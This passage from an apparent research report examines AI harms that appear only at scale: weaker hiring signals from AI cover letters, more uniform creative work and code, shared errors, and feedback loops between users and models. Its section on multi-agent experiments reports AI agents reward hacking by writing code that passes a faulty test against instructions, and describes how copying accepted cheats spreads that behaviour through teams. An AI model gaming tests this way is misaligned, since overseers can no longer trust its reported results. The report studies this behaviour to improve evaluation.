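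Real employers had other information about workers. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same website's AI tool, which launched in April 2023 for workers on certain paid plans. Access to the tool raised a worker's chance of a callback by about 5 percent, although this estimate is not robust. Across the market, the correlation between tailored letters and callbacks fell by 52 percent. It also fell for letters written without the tool, so workers who tailored their own letters got less credit for it. Employers gave more weight to work history, and the correlation between callbacks and reputation scores rose by 22 percent. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages.

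The simulation therefore probably overstates the damage, at least in the short run. But who gets hired may have changed even though total hiring didn't. The simulation itself predicted a fall of only 1.5 percent in hires per job, despite a large shift towards less able workers. The observations also end five months after the launch, when the tool was writing about 17 percent of letters.

Columbia Business School describes experiments in which generative AI reduced evaluators' ability to tell skilled candidates from less qualified ones by 4 to 9 percent. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports field experiments in which language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interviews. The benefit to each applicant may therefore be small even before rivals use the same tools.

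Preference data can't reveal losses that appear only when everyone uses the system. A rater who compares an AI-written letter with the applicant's own draft may correctly judge the AI's version better. But the comparison leaves out the rival applicants and the employer, who can no longer tell the applicants apart when they all use AI.

### Better work that is more alike

People can also lose variety even when no one receives a bad answer. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered help.

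Stories by writers who could ask AI for five ideas scored 8.1 percent higher on novelty and 9.0 percent higher on usefulness, which included suitability for publication, than stories written without AI. Less creative writers gained most. But the AI-assisted stories were also more similar to one another, and the increase was about a tenth of the full range of similarity scores among stories written without AI. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI but readers as a group get a narrower range of stories.

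Later studies mostly point the same way. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 28 studies with a total of 8,214 participants. People working with AI produced ideas that were 0.27 standard deviations more creative but 0.86 standard deviations less diverse. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared human ideas with those of GPT-3 and GPT-4 in five datasets, and the models' ideas were less diverse in every one.

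Competition between developers might preserve variety if their models gave different ideas, but *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found that different models gave similar answers. The study had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each. It converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent meaning and scored the lists' similarity, with 1 as the maximum. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Each model's own answers to the same request were also similar, with an average above 0.8 for 79 percent of combinations of model and request.

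Those numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar different answers to the same question normally are. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20 to 32 percent of pairs of answers with different ideas also scored above 0.8, because they answered the same request. The original study's pairs still scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. But neither study collected human answers for comparison, and Schaeffer and colleagues showed that changing the prompt reliably increased variety.

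When they asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the answers compared it to a river. If 30 pupils each handed in one of those answers, their teacher could expect about 24 of them to compare time to a river. Any one of those 24 might be a good metaphor, and a rater who saw it alone would have no reason to object.

People's finished work may vary more than the suggestions models give them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) analysed 61,565 programs submitted to 285 machine-learning contests on the website Kaggle. Many such programs need an arbitrary starting number for their random choices. Programmers have long favoured 42, and by May 2026 it appeared in 91.9 percent of programs that set such a number. After ChatGPT's release, programs also became more alike in details such as variable names and the code for loading data. But the methods contestants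 chose did not become detectably more alike over time.

Burtch suggests that people keep control of the choices they care about and leave the rest to the model. This would explain why code became uniform in its details while the main ideas stayed varied. The main ideas may not stay varied in tasks where users leave those to the model too. Kaggle also rewards people for beating their rivals, which gives them a reason to differ. Even so, methods were slightly more similar in contests with more AI-written code, although this link was about half as strong as the one for wording.

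Shared mistakes are a more serious problem than shared metaphors. Suppose many clinics use AI systems that each miss 1 percent of rare diseases. If the systems make their mistakes independently, a patient with a rare disease who consults two clinics has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being missed by both. If both clinics use the same system, the chance is 1 in 100. The harm rate per consultation is the same either way, so a developer who tested one consultation at a time would see no difference.

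### Cheating that spreads among agents

Developers commonly test AI agents alone, but agents often work in teams, where they can read one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how this affects cheating, with 20,111 agents, mostly copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that any correct program would fail, and the instructions prohibited getting around the test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or stop and report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer needed to pass the test. In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' programs, usually with each one labeled as accepted or rejected.

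Only 4 percent of agents cheated when the record contained only honest work, but 94 percent did when it contained an accepted cheat. A developer who measured a harm rate of 4 percent in isolated agents could therefore badly underestimate the rate in a team, and the error would grow with the team's size.

As a rough illustration, suppose each of *n* agents cheats with probability 0.04 in the first round, the record accepts every cheat, and everyone reads the record. The expected rate in the second round is then

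$$0.94\,[1-0.96^n] + 0.04 \times 0.96^n$$

This gives 18 percent for a team of 4, 47 percent for a team of 16 and 92 percent for a team of 100. The agents are identical in every case, but a larger team is more likely to include a first cheat for the others to copy.

Real teams may do better or worse than this. In one experiment, 2 of 159 agents in teams of 256 cheated when the record was empty. In another, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Vaid traced that figure to a sentence saying programs would be accepted if they passed the visible tests. Lone agents given the same sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for team agents with an empty record and no such sentence. That part of the problem belongs under *C*, the test conditions, because a developer could find it by testing a single agent with the right instructions.

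Rejecting cheats offered limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Agents apparently got a working method from the record as well as a sign of approval.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents who cheated rose from 11 percent in the round after the planted agent first cheated to 30 percent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. But the cheating did not carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

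Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that in another study, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A model's resistance in one setting may not carry over to another.

These results come from real models in artificial teams. Every task was a programming problem that no agent could pass honestly, and most of the experiments began with a planted cheat. We do not know how often agents meet such problems in ordinary use. But the spread of cheating does not depend on one experimental set-up. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found that cheating passed between agents through code, shared memory and written plans, and that small open-weight models could lead stronger ones to cheat.

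Group size can matter even without cheating. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that agents playing a simple coordination game developed biases that the individual models did not have, and that the effect did not change in proportion to group size. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested how agents' opinions follow the majority in groups of 20 to 500, and concluded that larger groups were at least as susceptible to collective misalignment as groups of 50. Developers therefore can't safely assume that a test with five agents predicts how 500 will behave.

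### When the target population moves

People change their habits after using a model, and developers may train the next model on what those people write, click and prefer. Earlier models then partly shape the population that a later model has to satisfy, whereas this report has so far treated that population as a fixed group that a developer could in principle sample.

*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) analyses such a loop mathematically, using models in which people repeatedly move towards an average. In a simple version, let *x* be users' average style and *m* the model's. In each round, users move a fraction *a* of the way towards the model, and retraining moves the model a fraction *b* of the way towards users:

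$$x_{t+1} = x_t + a(m_t - x_t), \qquad m_{t+1} = m_t + b(x_t - m_t)$$

Both approach the same final value,

$$\frac{b\,x_0 + a\,m_0}{a+b}$$

Suppose users start at an average of 40 on a 100-point scale of formality, the model starts at 60, and in each round each moves a tenth of the way toward the other. They will converge at 50, and half of the 20-point gap will have closed because users changed. A developer who tracked only the gap might conclude that training had fitted the model to its users. The differences between users would also shrink by a tenth in each round, so after ten rounds only about 35 percent of the original spread would remain.

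This is a model, and nobody has measured its two fractions for a real chatbot. For evidence of one half of the loop, *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an analysis of 880,000 texts, which found that language models made writing more uniform while the core content stayed the same. Preferences may shift too. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, people with a sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, so by the third week the chatbot had already influenced the people rating it.

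The evidence for the other half, in which changed habits feed into later models, is mostly indirect. Developers who train on recent public code will train on programs in which 42 is far more common than it used to be. More worryingly, Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat could enter a training set and produce lasting misalignment, but the experiments did not test this.

A developer could measure how users change by having a new random sample of them rate a fixed set of old responses every year. Because the responses stay the same, a steady rise in their scores would suggest that users had changed. Raters with little chatbot experience would provide another comparison, but they are becoming scarce and may be unusual in other ways.

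### Adaptation and benefits at scale

The first effects of a new technology may not last, because people and institutions adapt. Employers on Freelancer.com relied less on cover letters within a month of the AI tool's launch, and experienced employers adjusted most. Employers could also set paid trial tasks or hold live interviews.

Adapting has drawbacks. When employers rely on work history instead of letters, newcomers have a harder time getting a first job, and 84 percent of the applicants in Galdin and Silbert's later data had never been hired on the website. A trial task also takes everyone more time than a letter did. And people can adapt only if someone notices the problem. Employers find out when a hire goes badly, but readers are unlikely to notice that some stories were never written.

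Other effects at scale are beneficial. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues asked more than 800 people for creative uses of everyday objects, such as a tyre. Participants first saw examples, some of them from earlier participants in the same condition, so each condition's ideas developed separately. The examples included no AI ideas, a few or many. Where there were many, participants' ideas became more diverse as a group, and did so faster, although individual ideas were no more creative.

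The tasks differed, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the story-writing experiment. Doshi and Hauser's writers asked a chatbot for a starting point and tended to follow it, while Ashkinaze and colleagues' participants saw AI ideas alongside other ideas. The AI examples may have added something new to worlds where people were otherwise borrowing from one another. Instructions also matter. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) examined 6,875 essays and found that AI made some features more uniform and others more varied, and that a more specific prompt reversed the effect on depth of argument.

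Good behaviour can also spread. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected. One warning from an honest teammate reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Timing also mattered. In another experiment, 82 percent of agents still cheated after a warning if the cheat had already been accepted in the record.

### Varying the treated share in AI trials

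The French design could test a developer's claim that a tutoring chatbot helps pupils learn. Researchers could randomly assign schools to give it to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of pupils, then choose the pupils by lottery. Comparing pupils within a school would show whether those with the chatbot gain an advantage over classmates without it. Comparing pupils without the chatbot across schools would show whether they lose out as more classmates use it, perhaps because teachers set harder work, or benefit, perhaps because classmates share what they have learned. Comparing the 100 percent schools with the 0 percent schools would show the total effect of giving the chatbot to everyone.

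The trial should also measure properties of groups of pupils, such as the variety of essays in a class and the correlation between homework marks and supervised exam marks. If the correlation is high in schools without the chatbot and low in schools where everyone has it, teachers have lost a way of finding out who needs help, even if every pupil's homework has improved.

Such trials need many schools, because pupils in the same school tend to have similar results. If the correlation within schools is 0.05, testing 100 pupils in one school gives about as much information as testing 17 pupils from 17 different schools. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups of schools would take about 24 schools per group, or 120 for all five shares. Detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations would take about 375 per group. This is expensive, but the French government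 ran its trial in 235 labour markets.

The same approach would work in firms. A software company could vary the share of its customers' teams that get a coding agent and measure whether errors become more alike, whether reviewers catch fewer of them, and whether junior staff still learn to find them. The researchers would have to set the share for whole firms or departments, since people who work together will copy one another.

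The main difficulty is finding places that don't affect one another. Crépon and colleagues warned that young graduates might compete with workers outside the trial, which would spread the displacement too thinly to detect. Freelancer.com is a single worldwide market, so every group of its workers is affected by the others. Researchers also can't keep a school entirely free of chatbots that pupils have on their phones. They could instead vary the share of people who get a new version or feature, which would measure its additional effect but not the effect of chatbots as a whole.

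Groups of agents avoid most of these problems, because a developer can create as many separate groups as it can afford and control everything the agents see. To test a new model, it could build groups in which the model makes up 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the agents, and record each kind of agent's harm rate at every share. If the new model's rate stays at 4 percent throughout, the result from isolated agents carries over to groups. If the older agents cheat more as the new model's share rises, the new model is causing harm that its own score leaves out.
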